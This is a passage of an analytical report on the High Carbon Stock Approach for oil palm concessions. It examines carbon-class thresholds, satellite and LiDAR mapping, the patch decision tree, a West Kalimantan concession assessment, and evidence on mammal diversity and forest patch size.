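Individual plots varied widely. The margins imply that plots in young regenerating forest typically lay about 37 tonnes from their average, and plots in scrub nearly 30 from theirs, so many must have been on the wrong side of the 35-tonne threshold. A scrub plot with 50 tonnes of carbon is therefore not proof that the company misclassified the land, and finding only 20 tonnes in a patch of young regenerating forest is not a good reason to clear it.

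The test could not distinguish high density forest from medium density forest, probably because the crews had measured only 22 plots in the two classes together. It also could not distinguish scrub from open land. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART suggested that later studies might merge each pair. This would not have changed which land the method protects, because it protects both forest classes and neither scrub nor open land.

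The sizes of the trees also differed between the classes. Trees less than 20 centimetres thick held about 76 per cent of the carbon in scrub and 55 per cent in young regenerating forest. The young forest also had a few trees over 50 centimetres thick, presumably left over from the older forest. These differences in structure became important when the method moved away from a fixed tonnage of carbon.

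### The plots left out

The team dropped 114 plots, more than a quarter of those it had visited. People had logged or otherwise disturbed 12 of them since the satellite passed over, 14 were changing from forest to open land or the reverse, and clouds had hidden three in the images. The other 85 were plantations, rice fields or mixed gardens.

The analysts left the 85 farmed plots out of the table's averages, which was reasonable in a study of natural vegetation. But they had listed only 25 of the 431 plots as plantation, so at least 60 of the farmed plots must have been mapped as one of the six vegetation classes. The mapped classes therefore include farmland that the averages leave out. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART concede that an area mapped as low density forest might be a timber plantation or a mixed garden.

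Of the 114 dropped plots, 97 were in the first concession. Surveyors placed plots there every 200 metres along a line, regardless of what was on the land, while the later random plots targeted particular classes of vegetation. This is partly why the later concessions had fewer dropped plots. The first concession probably gives a better idea of how much farmland an analyst should expect to find in the green parts of a map.

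The order of the work raises a more serious doubt. The team settled the final class boundaries after visiting the land, then used the same plots to test whether the classes differed. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART stress that they kept the plot measurements as they were and changed only the sorting. That rules out one kind of fudging, but if analysts can adjust a map after seeing what grows there, its classes would be expected to hold different amounts of carbon. The two companies proposed a better test, in which one team would draw the map and a second, independent team would measure the plots.

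They were frank about other limits too:

- Crews worked only where villagers allowed them to, so the sample was not fully valid statistically. Villagers' worries about compensation delayed the work in the second and third concessions, and one of these supplied only 11 plots.
- Some images were up to two years old, long enough for loggers or farmers to have changed the land. Assessors must now start from images less than a year old.
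- The small plots suited badly degraded land better than dense forest.
- Low density forest and young regenerating forest were hard to tell apart in the images. This mattered little for the line, because the method protects both.

In their slides, Dharsono and colleagues listed "insufficient ground truthing", meaning that too few people had checked the map against the land. They concluded that the method was practical and robust in GAR's Kalimantan concessions but needed more fieldwork before anyone could rely on it across Indonesia. Greenpeace (2013) described the aim of the study as a "practical, scientifically robust and cost-effective methodology". "Practical" and "cost-effective" seem fair, but "scientifically robust" is generous for a boundary that rested on 140 plots in one part of Borneo and on maps that the analysts had corrected after their visits.

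### From tonnes to structure

The second version of the manual, Toolkit 2.0, came out in 2017, after the first had already dropped the fixed carbon threshold. Module 4 of Toolkit 2.0 covers how vegetation is classified. According to Lang and colleagues, the assessor in a full assessment under these rules considers carbon along with which species are present, how far the canopy has closed and how far the regrowth has advanced towards mature forest.

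Judging land by the structure of its vegetation helps where a carbon test gives the wrong answer, such as in heath forest or a grassy field with a few huge trees, because an assessor on the ground can see whether the canopy is closed and which species grow there. But outsiders find this judgement harder to check than a tonnage, which anyone with the tree measurements can recalculate. Two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a stand of saplings is scrub or young forest.

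Module 4 still gives a range of carbon for each class. Mappers use these ranges to make "indicative" maps before anyone has fully assessed the land.

| Class | Average in the 2011 survey (tC/ha) | Range for indicative maps (tC/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| High density forest | 192 | Over 150 |
| Medium density forest | 166 | 90–150 |
| Low density forest | 107 | 75–90 |
| Young regenerating forest | 60 | 35–75 |
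| Scrub | 27 | 15–35 |
| Open land | 17 | Under 15 |

Half of the 2011 averages fall outside the range for their own class. By these ranges, the average medium density forest in Kalimantan would count as high density, the average low density forest as medium, and the average open land as scrub. These changes don't affect what a company may clear, because none of them crosses the threshold of 35. But they show that a mapper who has only carbon figures and an assessor who looks at the trees can put the same land in different classes. Near 35, such a disagreement would affect whether the land counts as forest.

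The method has been used far more since 2011. HCV Network's *Continuous improvement approach for better focus, clarity and efficiency* reports that more than 110 combined assessments had been done by the time the method's joint manual with the High Conservation Value system came up for revision in 2023. Completing an assessment does not independently test its accuracy, and the steps that caused trouble in 2011 still raise questions. The High Carbon Stock Approach's web page *The HCSA Toolkit* lists notes issued in reply to technical queries on subjects including land-cover categories, the number and location of plots, the age of satellite images, and accuracy thresholds in "challenging land cover contexts".

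### Lasers

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to judge the height of trees in a flat picture. An aircraft can measure it with a laser scanner, a technique called LiDAR. The scanner sends pulses of light downwards and times their return, some from the treetops and some from the ground, and the difference in times gives the height of the trees. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART had already suggested LiDAR for future work.

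*A regional model for estimating the aboveground carbon density* (2017), a study of laser scanning in Borneo, estimates carbon from both the height of the forest and its canopy cover, because a few tall trees over bare ground hold much less carbon than a full stand of the same height. It suggests that scanning could make HCS assessments more precise and extend them over larger areas, and notes that the revision of the method then in preparation gave scanning a much larger role. Assessors may now choose between laser surveys and ordinary forest plots. Those who choose lasers still need some plots on the ground to establish how much carbon corresponds to the forest shape that the scanner measures.

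Lang and colleagues estimate that scanning costs roughly €200 to €500 per square kilometre. Scanning a concession of 20,000 hectares would therefore cost €40,000 to €100,000, which a large company can afford. Scanning all of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines would cost €0.5 to €1.2 billion.

### Machine learning and large maps

Lang and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, funded by the chocolate company Barry Callebaut, looked for a cheaper way to cover all three countries. They used free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which show the ground in 10-metre squares, and data from GEDI, a laser scanner on the International Space Station that measures vegetation height well but only at scattered points. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the height at those points from the images, then used it to estimate the height everywhere else.

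A second group of networks estimated carbon from height. For this step, the researchers used an aerial laser survey of Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, and set aside part of the surveyed area for testing. Finally, they applied the carbon ranges from Module 4 and masked out towns and plantations of oil palm and coconut.

The map correctly classified 86 per cent of the test area as either HCS forest or degraded land. Across all six classes, its accuracy was only 48 per cent, with most errors between neighbouring classes. It showed 24 per cent of the degraded land as forest and 9 per cent of the forest as degraded.

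The map's 86 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The error rates imply that about two-thirds of the test area was forest, so a map that labelled everything forest would have been about 67 per cent accurate. They also imply that about a fifth of the land the map would release for planting was HCS forest. Errors were more common near the cut-off between forest and degraded land, where the map classed 19 per cent of young regenerating forest as degraded, about twice the rate for HCS forest as a whole.

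The typical error in height was 6.3 metres, while the trees on the imagined hectare are about eight metres tall. The typical error in carbon was 38.6 tC/ha, which is more than the threshold. Errors of that size matter little in tall forest with 150 tC/ha or on bare ground, but they make the map unreliable for regrowth with 40 tC/ha.

The test also compared one estimate of carbon with another. The "correct" classes came from sorting the laser survey's estimates into the same carbon ranges, so the result does not show how often the map would agree with an assessor who considered species and structure. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a test in Sabah does not establish how well the map works in Sumatra or Papua. They also warn that the map may count rubber gardens and mixed tree crops as HCS forest, and the 2011 survey lost 85 plots to much the same problem.

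More recently, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) mapped the world's forest as it stood in 2020 to support the EU's law on deforestation-free products. Experts checked the map against 21,752 sample units, and the JRC's *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* reports an overall accuracy of 91 per cent, though 18 per cent of what the map showed as forest was not forest. The map defines forest by the height of the trees and leaves out trees on farmland, so its accuracy is no guide to how well a satellite can separate young regenerating forest from scrub. The JRC describes use of the map as neither mandatory nor legally binding.

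The organisation behind the High Carbon Stock Approach is similarly cautious about its own large maps. It first designed its mapping procedure for single concessions, and later published a framework for mapping whole regions, drawing on trials that included the work with ETH Zurich. Mappers have covered more than 6 million hectares in Mexico, Peru, Ghana, Indonesia and elsewhere, according to the organisation's *New HCSA Large-scale Mapping Framework Published*. Governments and buyers can use such maps to see where HCS forest is likely to be and which farmers to approach first. But the organisation requires better accuracy and further validation before anyone uses them to plan land use or monitor deforestation, so a company that wants to plant must still measure trees on the ground.

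## How does a map of forest become a map of what may be cleared?

The satellite work and tree measurements give a company a map of the HCS forest on its concession. On most concessions this forest is scattered among fields, roads and plantations, with some patches covering several hundred hectares and others smaller than a football stadium. The method requires the company to keep some of these patches and lets it clear others, but the map alone does not show which.

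In their introduction to the HCS Approach Steering Group's 2015 manual, Peter Heng of GAR, Scott Poynton of TFT and Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace asked whether to "sacrifice" smaller patches in order to concentrate on large, well-connected ones. The method allows this, with limits. Campaigners could accept it because big blocks of forest are more likely to survive. Companies had a more practical interest, and the three men wrote that the method should consider a company's "operational reality".

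The current rules are a 14-step decision tree in Module 5 of Toolkit 2.0, which the High Carbon Stock Approach's *Resources* page lists as "HCS Forest Patch Analysis and Protection". Xu (2019) reproduces the module's August 2017 diagram in *High Carbon Stock Approach and Analysis to Southeast Asia Regions*.

| Step | What happens | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assessors lay the vegetation map over maps of community land, HCV areas, peat and riverbanks | Surveys and talks with villagers |
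| 2 | They merge HCS forest that physically touches into patches | Software |
| 3 | They keep every patch with a core of more than 100 ha (high priority) | Arithmetic |
| 4–5 | They keep smaller patches within 200 m of a high-priority patch | Arithmetic |
| 6 | They sort the rest into medium priority (core of 10–100 ha) and low priority (under 10 ha) | Arithmetic |
| 7 | They keep medium-priority patches that face little risk from people | Distances, and a view of what counts as a risk |
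| 8 | They keep high-risk patches that contain more than 10 ha of low density forest or denser | Arithmetic |
| 9–10 | They check doubtful patches for biodiversity | Judgement in the field |
| 11–13 | They merge the kept patches with other protected land, add links between them, smooth the boundaries and swap land | Design and bargaining |
| 14 | They check the plan on the ground | Judgement in the field |

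### Cores and edges

The core of a patch is the area left after excluding a 100-metre strip around its edge, where conditions outside the forest have the most effect. For a rectangular patch measured in metres, the core area is (length − 200) × (width − 200).

Two patches of the same area can have very different cores. A square of 1,300 by 1,300 metres covers 169 hectares. Its core is 1,100 by 1,100 metres, or 121 hectares, so the square has high priority and the company must keep it. A strip of 400 by 4,225 metres covers the same area, but its core is only 200 by 4,025 metres, or about 80 hectares, so the strip has medium priority and has to go through more tests.

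A patch 200 metres wide or less has no core, however long it is. A circular patch needs the least forest to contain 100 hectares of core, about 139 hectares in total. A strip 400 metres wide needs 208 hectares. Whether 100 hectares of core is enough for the animals that live there is a separate, ecological question.

Small changes to the map can have large effects on the result of this test. Suppose an analyst wrongly marks a band 100 metres wide across the middle of the square as scrub. The band takes up only 13 hectares, but it leaves two patches of 600 by 1,300 metres, each with a core of 44 hectares. Neither has high priority any longer. Although the patches are only 100 metres apart, the 200-metre rule does not apply, because it measures the distance to a high-priority patch and none remains. Such errors are quite likely at the boundary between scrub and young regenerating forest.

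A company could clear forest before the land use plan protects it. HCV Resource Network's *HCV-HCSA Assessment Manual* (2017), the official guide for assessors who apply the method together with the High Conservation Value system, therefore makes it a precondition that the company stop all clearing until the plan is complete. A footnote allows land preparation before then where the community has consented and nobody contests the use of the land.

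The order of the first steps matters too. Rosoman (2015), in *What's new with the HCS Approach*, slides from his time as chair of the Steering Group, puts community mapping first, so that assessors can exclude villagers' land before they analyse the patches. This exclusion can lower the priority of the surrounding forest. If the software treats the edge of an excluded one-hectare field in the middle of the square like any other edge, the core loses the field and a 100-metre margin round it, about 8 hectares altogether. Three such fields, spaced well apart, would bring the core below 100 hectares.

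### Following two patches through the tree

Suppose the strip lies 600 metres from the square, and a public road runs 500 metres from its other side. The strip's core is too small for step 3, and the strip is too far from the square to count as connected. If it were 150 metres from the square, the company would have to keep all 169 hectares without further tests.

As a medium-priority patch, the strip goes on to the risk assessment in step 7. Assessors look at how close it is to roads, settlements, waterways that people travel on, and activities such as mining, logging and plantations. A patch far from all of these is low-risk, and the company keeps it. Xu, who programmed the early steps of the tree for the land around Bangkok, counted a patch as high-risk if it was within two kilometres of a settlement or one kilometre of a road, farmland or palm oil mill. By that standard, the strip is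 high-risk.

The risk test makes forest harder to keep where people are most likely to destroy it. This can be reasonable, because setting aside a patch that someone else will clear within a few years does nothing for conservation, and the company might do better to spend the effort on forest that can last. But the company may itself be the threat, since plantations are among the listed risks and a concession is meant to become one. Few patches on a concession are likely to be far from every road, village and plantation. In Xu's trial near Bangkok, no isolated medium-priority patch was low-risk.

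If the high-risk strip contains more than 10 hectares of low density forest or denser, the company still has to keep it and take action against the risk. Suppose that 15 hectares at one end are low density forest and the other 154 are young regrowth. The company would have to keep all 169 hectares. If only 8 hectares were older forest, the strip would go to a biodiversity check instead, and what happened to it would depend on what the assessors found there.

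Assessors first do a quick check for signs that a patch may be valuable, such as streams or steep slopes. If this doesn't establish whether the patch is valuable, they do a fuller rapid biodiversity assessment. They can skip this second stage if their HCV survey has already covered the patch.

Now take a small square of 400 by 400 metres, far from any other forest. It covers 16 hectares and has a core of 4, so it has low priority. What happens next depends on how much forest there is in the wider landscape:

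- Where natural forest covers 30 to 80 per cent of the landscape, the patch goes straight into the category the diagram labels "give and take" or "develop". The company may probably clear it.
- Where forest covers less than 30 per cent, the patch gets a biodiversity check first, since the few small pieces that remain may be all that local wildlife has left.

The tree has no route for landscapes with more than 80 per cent forest cover, and the assessment manual excludes them.

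The result of the 30 per cent test can depend on where assessors draw the boundary of the landscape around a concession. HCV Resource Network's manual allows them to use the watershed, a unit of a suitable size such as 50,000 or 100,000 hectares, or a radius of 5 kilometres around the concession. They have to explain their choice. If a concession lies between a large forest and a plain full of farms, each boundary could give a different percentage, so a 16-hectare patch could need a biodiversity check under one but not another.

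Whether the company may clear the hectare of twelve-year regrowth imagined earlier now depends heavily on where it is. The company must keep it if it lies inside the big square, but would probably be allowed to clear the same trees if they stood in the isolated small patch, in a landscape with 40 per cent forest.

### Give and take

The tests up to step 10 deal with patches one at a time, and the resulting map can be very untidy. Steps 11 to 13 turn it into a plan. Assessors merge the patches they have kept with peat, riverbanks, the environmental categories of HCV land and other protected land. They then search at least 5 kilometres around for medium- and low-priority patches that could link these areas with other large forests. A small patch can be reconsidered at this stage, since animals might use it as a stepping stone between two bigger blocks. *Pengenalan HCS* (2017), a set of Indonesian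 training slides, lists the choice between corridors and stepping stones as a separate decision. A continuous corridor would take more land out of planting, so the choice is also partly financial.

The next step is an exchange called "give and take." The company may straighten the boundary of the conservation area by clearing narrow "fingers" of forest that stick out and letting trees grow back in "pockets" that cut into it. It may also swap whole patches. The only firm condition in the diagram is that the area restored or filled in for conservation must be larger than the area released for planting.

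Suppose the company wants to plant the 16-hectare patch and offers in return to restore 16.9 hectares of scrub, in a band 130 metres wide along one side of the big square. The square becomes a rectangle of 1,430 by 1,300 metres, and its core grows from 121 hectares to about 135. Clearing the small patch removes 4 hectares of core, so the exchange adds about 10 hectares of core overall.

The exchange is unequal, even though the forest gains area on paper. The company clears 16 hectares of standing trees at once and receives credit for 16.9 hectares of scrub that may take decades to become comparable forest, if it ever does. The condition compares areas and does not account for the age of the trees or the species that live among them. A stricter rule might have required the restoration to succeed first, but companies would then have had to wait many years to plant the land, and few would have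 made the exchange.

A company would want the option because a few large blocks of forest are much cheaper to manage than dozens of small ones. The small patch has 100 metres of boundary for every hectare of forest, compared with about 31 for the big square. Somebody has to mark that boundary, watch it and plan roads and rows of palms around it. Companies also have to know whether enough plantable land will remain, and HCV Resource Network notes that some may use an assessment to find out whether a project is financially viable.

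The diagram applies the exchange to medium-priority patches as well as low-priority ones. A company could perhaps even propose clearing the strip, which had passed the earlier tests, if it restored more than 169 hectares elsewhere, so the map may not give a plantation manager a fixed boundary.

The result is an Integrated Conservation and Land Use Plan, which divides the land into areas for conservation, planting and community use. According to the High Carbon Stock Approach, the company and the communities should agree on the plan before operations begin, so that everyone knows who has which rights and duties in each area. Communities have the right to refuse.

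The assessors work through the decision tree as far as step 13, then hand over a report with maps and recommendations. The company and the communities negotiate the final plan. *Guidance for using the HCV-HCSA assessment report template* includes a section where assessors can comment on the tree's outcome and explain a result that looks wrong. The quality check on their report covers the areas they propose for conservation, community use and planting, but not the plan that is later negotiated.

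### PT Agrolestari Mandiri

PT SMART's *High Carbon Stock (HCS) Assessment PT. Agrolestari Mandiri (AMNL)* (2017) shows how this works on one of GAR's concessions. PT Agrolestari Mandiri is a GAR subsidiary in the Ketapang district of West Kalimantan. The area on its permits shrank from 27,500 hectares in 2004 to about 18,470 in 2008. The assessment follows the 2015 version of the tree, which had the same thresholds for core area and much the same tests. Everyone on the assessment team worked for TFT or GAR. They began interpreting satellite images in July 2014 and finished the report more than three years later.

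| Class | Hectares | Share of concession |
|---|---|---|
| Medium density forest | 95 | 0.5% |
| Low density forest | 1,075 | 5.8% |
| Young regenerating forest | 1,079 | 5.8% |
| Scrub | 2,257 | 12.2% |
| Open land | 13,967 | 75.6% |

About 2,249 hectares, or 12 per cent of the concession, were therefore HCS forest. Almost half of that was young regenerating forest, so the result depended heavily on the boundary with scrub. PT SMART reports that its survey clearly separated the two classes, with averages of 54 tonnes of carbon per hectare in young regenerating forest and 24 in scrub. However, its own Scheffé test does not separate them as clearly, because the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 74 tonnes per hectare and so includes zero.

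As in the 2011 survey, a few plots in very dense forest probably distorted the test. The two at PT Agrolestari Mandiri averaged 590 tonnes but differed so much from each other that they account for nearly all the variation within classes. The smaller spreads that PT SMART gives for young regenerating forest and scrub suggest that the difference was real. Still, the report calls the difference significant even though it failed the report's own test.

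The team then ran the patches through the tree.

| Result of the tests | Hectares | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 1,562 | Conserve |
| Connected to a high-priority patch | 11 | Conserve |
| Medium priority, low risk | 14 | Conserve |
| Medium priority, high risk, under 10 ha of denser forest | 235 | Check for biodiversity |
| Low priority | 382 | Develop |
| Not HCS forest | 16,269 | Develop |

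These figures contain about 45 hectares less HCS forest than the map of classes, and PT SMART does not explain the difference. The first test alone was enough to decide what to do with 71 per cent of the forest, nearly all of it in the middle of the concession, where low density forest grows on swampy peat. That land would have been hard to plant, and GAR had already banned planting on peat, so the decision tree put less plantable land off limits than the total suggests.

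The risk test again put almost all the forest in one class, since 94 per cent of the unconnected medium-priority forest was high-risk. The 235 hectares that needed a biodiversity check were in five patches. Four of these adjoined HCV areas, so the team added them to the conservation area without a survey. Assessors visited the fifth, of 34 hectares, in May 2016 and found a spring and swamp forest that stays flooded all year. They recommended keeping the patch. But it was also important to local people, and the report suggests either compensating them for the land or managing it jointly with them.

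The 382 hectares of low-priority patches are more troubling. The team treated them as part of a landscape with more than 30 per cent forest cover, although HCS forest covered only 12 per cent of the concession. That may well have been right, because one of the conserved patches in the north connects with a government protection forest outside the concession. But the patches went directly into the category for development, whereas in a landscape below 30 per cent every low-priority patch would have needed a biodiversity check first.

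In late 2016 the team visited 33 small patches covering about 185 hectares. It recommended conserving 22 of them (about 117 hectares) and developing only three (11 hectares). For the other eight it recommended what Indonesian planters call an "enclave", land inside a concession that usually stays with the people who hold it, either alone or combined with conservation or development. These recommendations were very different from the decision tree's results.

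Their recommendations seem not to have changed the totals. The final conservation figure of 1,788 hectares is exactly the sum of the high-priority, connected and low-risk patches and the four patches beside HCV areas, so it cannot include another 117 hectares. The low-priority total is 382 hectares, as it was before the visits. PT SMART describes this land as available for oil palm in the summary and the conclusions, but the final table labels all of it "enclave".

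| Final recommendation | Hectares | Share of concession |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 1,788 | 9.7% |
| Conservation and enclave | 34 | 0.2% |
| Enclave (table) or development (text) | 382 | 2.1% |
| Development | 16,269 | 88.1% |

The plan would keep about 83 per cent of the HCS forest that went through the decision tree. The report supports three possible outcomes for the other 17 per cent: the company might plant the land, villagers might keep it, or much of it might stay forest if the field team's advice is followed. A buyer in Switzerland could check the arithmetic for the 1,562 hectares of high-priority forest with a satellite image and software, but would have to ask GAR what it intended to do with the remaining 382 hectares.

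Even the 16,269 hectares marked for development could not be planted yet. According to PT SMART, it still had to combine the results with the HCV map, map the land together with the villages, and then reach an agreement with the people who lived there. Toolkit 2.0 puts those overlays in step 1, but at PT Agrolestari Mandiri the company had sorted the forest into land to keep and land to clear before it finished mapping who was using it.

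## Does the method protect forest worth protecting?

The plan for PT Agrolestari Mandiri would keep about 1,800 hectares of forest. That helps wildlife only if the forest holds more animals than the land the company may clear, or will once it recovers, and if the trees are still standing years later. GAR and SMART had assumed that a forest's carbon was a good enough guide to its wildlife. Ecologists in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, have since tested that assumption with cameras.

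### Mammals on either side of the line

Deere, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2017), in *High Carbon Stock forests provide co-benefits for tropical biodiversity*, used the method's vegetation classes to map about 13,000 hectares of logged forest and plantations. Between May and September 2015 they placed automatic cameras at 130 sites for 42 nights each. They got usable data from 115 sites and identified 28 mammal species, including orangutans, sun bears and clouded leopards.

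A camera often misses animals that live nearby. The researchers therefore divided the 42 nights into six weeks and used the weeks in which each species appeared to estimate how many species each camera had missed. A species with a one-in-five chance of passing the camera in any week would go unrecorded for all six weeks about 26 per cent of the time. The correction added about four species to the count at an average site.

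| Land | Camera sites | Estimated species per site | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous logged forest, for comparison | 27 | 14.1 | Yes |
| High, medium and low density forest | 23 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Young regenerating forest | 16 | 8.2 | Yes |
| Scrub and open land | 26 | 10.6 | No |
| Oil palm | 23 | 4.5 | No |

In this landscape, every kind of natural vegetation had far more species than oil palm. But the young regenerating forest that the method protects had fewer species than the scrub and open land that a company may clear. It also had fewer threatened species and fewer species sensitive to disturbance.

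Deere and colleagues describe their results more favourably, writing that HCS forest had mammal diversity comparable to that of continuous forest. That is roughly right for the denser classes, although these also had nearly three fewer species per site than continuous forest. The researchers attribute the poor result for young regenerating forest to the difficulty of distinguishing it from scrub on the map. This can't be the whole explanation, because random mapping errors would make the two classes look more alike and would not make scrub score higher. Young regenerating forest had only 16 cameras, so conditions at those sites may have affected the result.

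Scrub may also have looked like better habitat than it was, because long-lived animals can remain for years on land that will not support them in the long run, and because there was little hunting in the area.

The evidence for carbon itself is better. Deere and colleagues used a detailed local carbon map covering 66 of the sites and found more threatened and disturbance-sensitive species where there was more carbon. The total number of species showed no such trend, because common animals that tolerate disturbance live almost anywhere. Carbon is therefore a fair guide for telling dense forest from nearly bare land, but a much weaker one near 35 tonnes, where companies and campaigners disagree.

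Carbon values from a coarse global map showed no relationship with any group of species. The global map's average for the camera sites was 152 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 23 on the local map.

Carbon may be an even worse guide in naturally open forests. *Protecting tropical forests from the rapid expansion of rubber using carbon payments* finds it unclear whether the method would protect the open forests of mainland South-East Asia or class them as suitable for planting.

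### How much forest mammals need

The 2015 survey compared vegetation types but did not test patch size. "I can't emphasize the fragmentation caveat enough," Deere said in Mongabay's *More big mammals found in high carbon forests says new study* (2017). Deere, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues then examined patch size in *Implications of zero-deforestation commitments* (2020). They placed cameras at 60 locations in continuous forest and 68 in fragments, and measured the core of each fragment as the method does.

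Patches with a core of more than 100 hectares, which the method always keeps, held more wildlife. Threatened species were about 37 per cent more abundant there than in medium-priority patches, and mammals heavier than 25 kilograms were about 40 per cent more abundant. Medium- and low-priority patches hardly differed from each other, so the 10-hectare threshold between them seems to make little difference to mammals.

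The researchers then asked how large a patch must be to hold all 38 species in the community. For each species, they estimated a relative abundance at a site, λ, and converted it into the chance that at least one animal of that species uses the site, 1 − e^(−λ). They added these chances to get the expected number of species at the site.

| Core area (ha) | Expected species | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
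| 10 | 12.7 | 33% |
| 100 | 13.4 | 35% |
| 500 | 16.6 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 28.5 | 75% |
| 3,200 | 38.0 | 100% |

These figures assume forest of average quality and no hunting. A square patch with a core of 3,200 hectares would be nearly six kilometres on each side. PT Agrolestari Mandiri had only about 2,250 hectares of HCS forest, so it could not have provided such a patch even if all that forest had been in one block.

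Hunting raises the requirement to about 27,500 hectares, which is larger than any of the four concessions in the 2011 survey. In better forest, the requirement falls to about 4,500 hectares with hunting and 2,100 without. Deere and colleagues estimated hunting pressure from the number of people living in the area and how long it would take them to reach each site, rather than by observing hunters directly. The effect on mammals as a whole was fairly weak, but deer, pigs and other hoofed animals declined steeply.

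The estimates for larger areas are very uncertain. The biggest fragment in the study covered 590 hectares, and beyond that the estimates continue the trend, adding about 0.8 species for every extra 100 hectares. At 3,200 hectares the uncertainty range is 27.5 to 49.6 species, although the community has only 38.

The comparison with 38 species also seems too severe. The whole community has 38 species, but the estimates are for single sampling locations, which are unlikely to have every species. In the 2015 survey, a typical camera site in continuous logged forest had about 14 of the 28 species recorded. A 100-hectare patch with 13 species at one location may therefore have lost much less than the 35 per cent figure suggests. Earlier research on oil palm landscapes had put the share of species surviving in forest patches at about 70 per cent, and Deere and colleagues estimate that mammals would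 need a 1,500-hectare core to come near that.

It still seems safe to say that a single patch just over the threshold cannot support all the mammals of a large forest. A buyer could easily think it can after seeing a map that marks such a patch "high priority", although the method does not guarantee this.

### The case for small patches and young trees

Defenders of small patches reply that animals can use several patches if they can move between them, and that a small patch may matter mainly for its location. Deere and colleagues largely agree. They found fewer mammals in patches far from continuous forest, and distance had about as strong an effect as core area. They recommend managing patches together across a landscape and keeping small fragments and riverbank forest as links, whatever priority the method gives them.

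The decision tree accounts for links between forest patches, but mostly at a late stage. Its early test checks only whether a high-priority patch lies within 200 metres, whereas Deere and colleagues measured the distance to forest of more than 10,000 hectares. A patch could easily pass this test and still be many kilometres from any forest of that size. The core test also gives a narrow strip of riverbank forest the lowest priority, even if it is the only route between two large forests.

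Yet companies could use the same study to argue for clearing small patches. Because these hold fewer animals, Deere and colleagues suggest that planting there could limit the harm, as long as the larger patches stay. Whether a 16-hectare patch is worth keeping therefore depends on what surrounds it.

Land set aside to link patches of forest also needs tree cover. In *Testing the benefits of conservation set-asides for improved habitat connectivity*, Scriven, Carlson and colleagues (2019) studied areas that plantations had set aside under the older High Conservation Value (HCV) system. Almost half the plantations had at least one area with a core of over 200 hectares, which the researchers considered large enough for species that depend on forest. But many of the areas had little forest cover, and the researchers wanted the RSPO to require companies to restore them.

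The other defence is that young forest will improve with time, which was the original reason for setting the threshold so low. It is also the best answer to the poor camera results for young regenerating forest, which Deere and colleagues expected to become more valuable as the trees grew.

For *Conservation set-asides improve carbon storage and support associated plant diversity* (2020), Fleiss, Waddell and colleagues measured trees in Sabah, in 14 set-asides on certified plantations and at four sites in continuous forest. The set-asides held an average of 52.8 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 30.3 for oil palm over its planting cycle, 101 for continuous logged forest and 126 for primary forest. Individual plots in the set-asides ranged from 7.8 to 115 tonnes. Plots with more carbon also had a greater variety of trees, saplings and seedlings.

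By these figures, setting aside a tenth of a plantation raises its average carbon by about 8 per cent, or by 20 per cent if the forest is as good as the best in the study.

Fleiss and colleagues counted fewer seedlings in the set-asides than in primary forest, 1.6 per square metre compared with 5.8, and concluded that the set-asides might not replace their trees without help. They suggested planting young trees and cutting back the woody climbers that smother them. They measured each site only once, so they could not tell whether its carbon was rising or falling. But their results make it risky to assume that a protected patch of young forest will become old forest on its own.

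Most of these set-asides were also older than the method. Twelve of the 14 were on plantations that companies had planted before 2005, generally in the parts unsuitable for oil palm. They show what forest fragments in plantations can hold, but a company following the method may have to give up land where oil palm would grow well.

### Hectares on a map

*Putting No Deforestation into Practice* (2019), the High Carbon Stock Approach's submission for a UN climate summit, reports close to 3 million hectares registered for assessment by March 2019 and over 575,000 hectares of HCS forest "identified for conservation". Slides from the same organisation break down a slightly smaller total of 548,520 hectares. About four-fifths of it was on pulpwood concessions. Only about 107,000 hectares came from palm oil, the industry the method was designed for.

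HCV Network's *Three Million Hectares and Counting* reports 3.2 million hectares assessed and 1.06 million designated as HCV management areas. These figures include assessments that used only the HCV system. The RSPO counts 551,637 hectares of HCV areas, HCS forest and peat as "protected" in its certified supply chains. The designated and "protected" areas probably overlap, and both totals are well below the HCSA's target, given in its *HCSA Annual Report 2021*, of conserving 5 million hectares of forest by 2025.

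The words "identified", "designated" and "protected" describe decisions about land, so they don't show whether the forest survived. There seems to be no published count of the HCS forest cleared or burned after assessments. High Carbon Stock Approach's *Forest Conservation & HCSA Assessments* describes a platform that uses satellite alerts to look for clearing and fires, and the highlights of the organisation's *HCSA Annual Report 2022* include a protocol for handling the alerts with member companies, but neither gives a total for forest lost. Satellite alerts would also miss hunting, which can remove most of the deer and pigs from a forest and leave the trees standing.

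A company's promise gives the forest little legal protection. The government has licensed the land for development, so if a company leaves some of it unplanted, the authorities may give that part to another company that would plant it. The second company would have no duty to follow the first one's conservation plan. The hectares would still appear in the old assessment, and the published totals don't show how often this has happened.

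The 2019 submission says that a further 7 million hectares were "prevented from deforestation". The slides give a range of 1.4 to 7 million hectares and call this "temporary prevention", a qualification missing from the submission. The figure presumably includes land where companies had promised not to clear forest while assessments were pending.

The 7 million hectares can hardly be the area that companies would otherwise have cleared. *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes* cites an estimate that Indonesia lost 117,000 hectares of forest a year to oil palm between 1995 and 2015. At that rate, clearing 7 million hectares would take about 60 years. The claim also covers other countries and crops, and some models had projected much faster clearing in Indonesia, of 7.5 to 21.1 million hectares between 2010 and 2030. But even the highest projection is only about 5.3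 million hectares in five years, roughly the time the Steering Group had existed.

### Clearing that would have happened anyway

To find out how much clearing a pledge prevented, researchers have to estimate how much the company would have cleared without it. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) estimated this for company pledges in general. They linked concessions to mills and mills to their owners, then compared concessions whose mill owners had made a pledge with those whose mill owners had not. The table shows the average share of forest that each group cleared for industrial oil palm per year.

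| Concessions | Number | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner had a pledge | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.6 |
| Mill owner had no pledge | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.5 |

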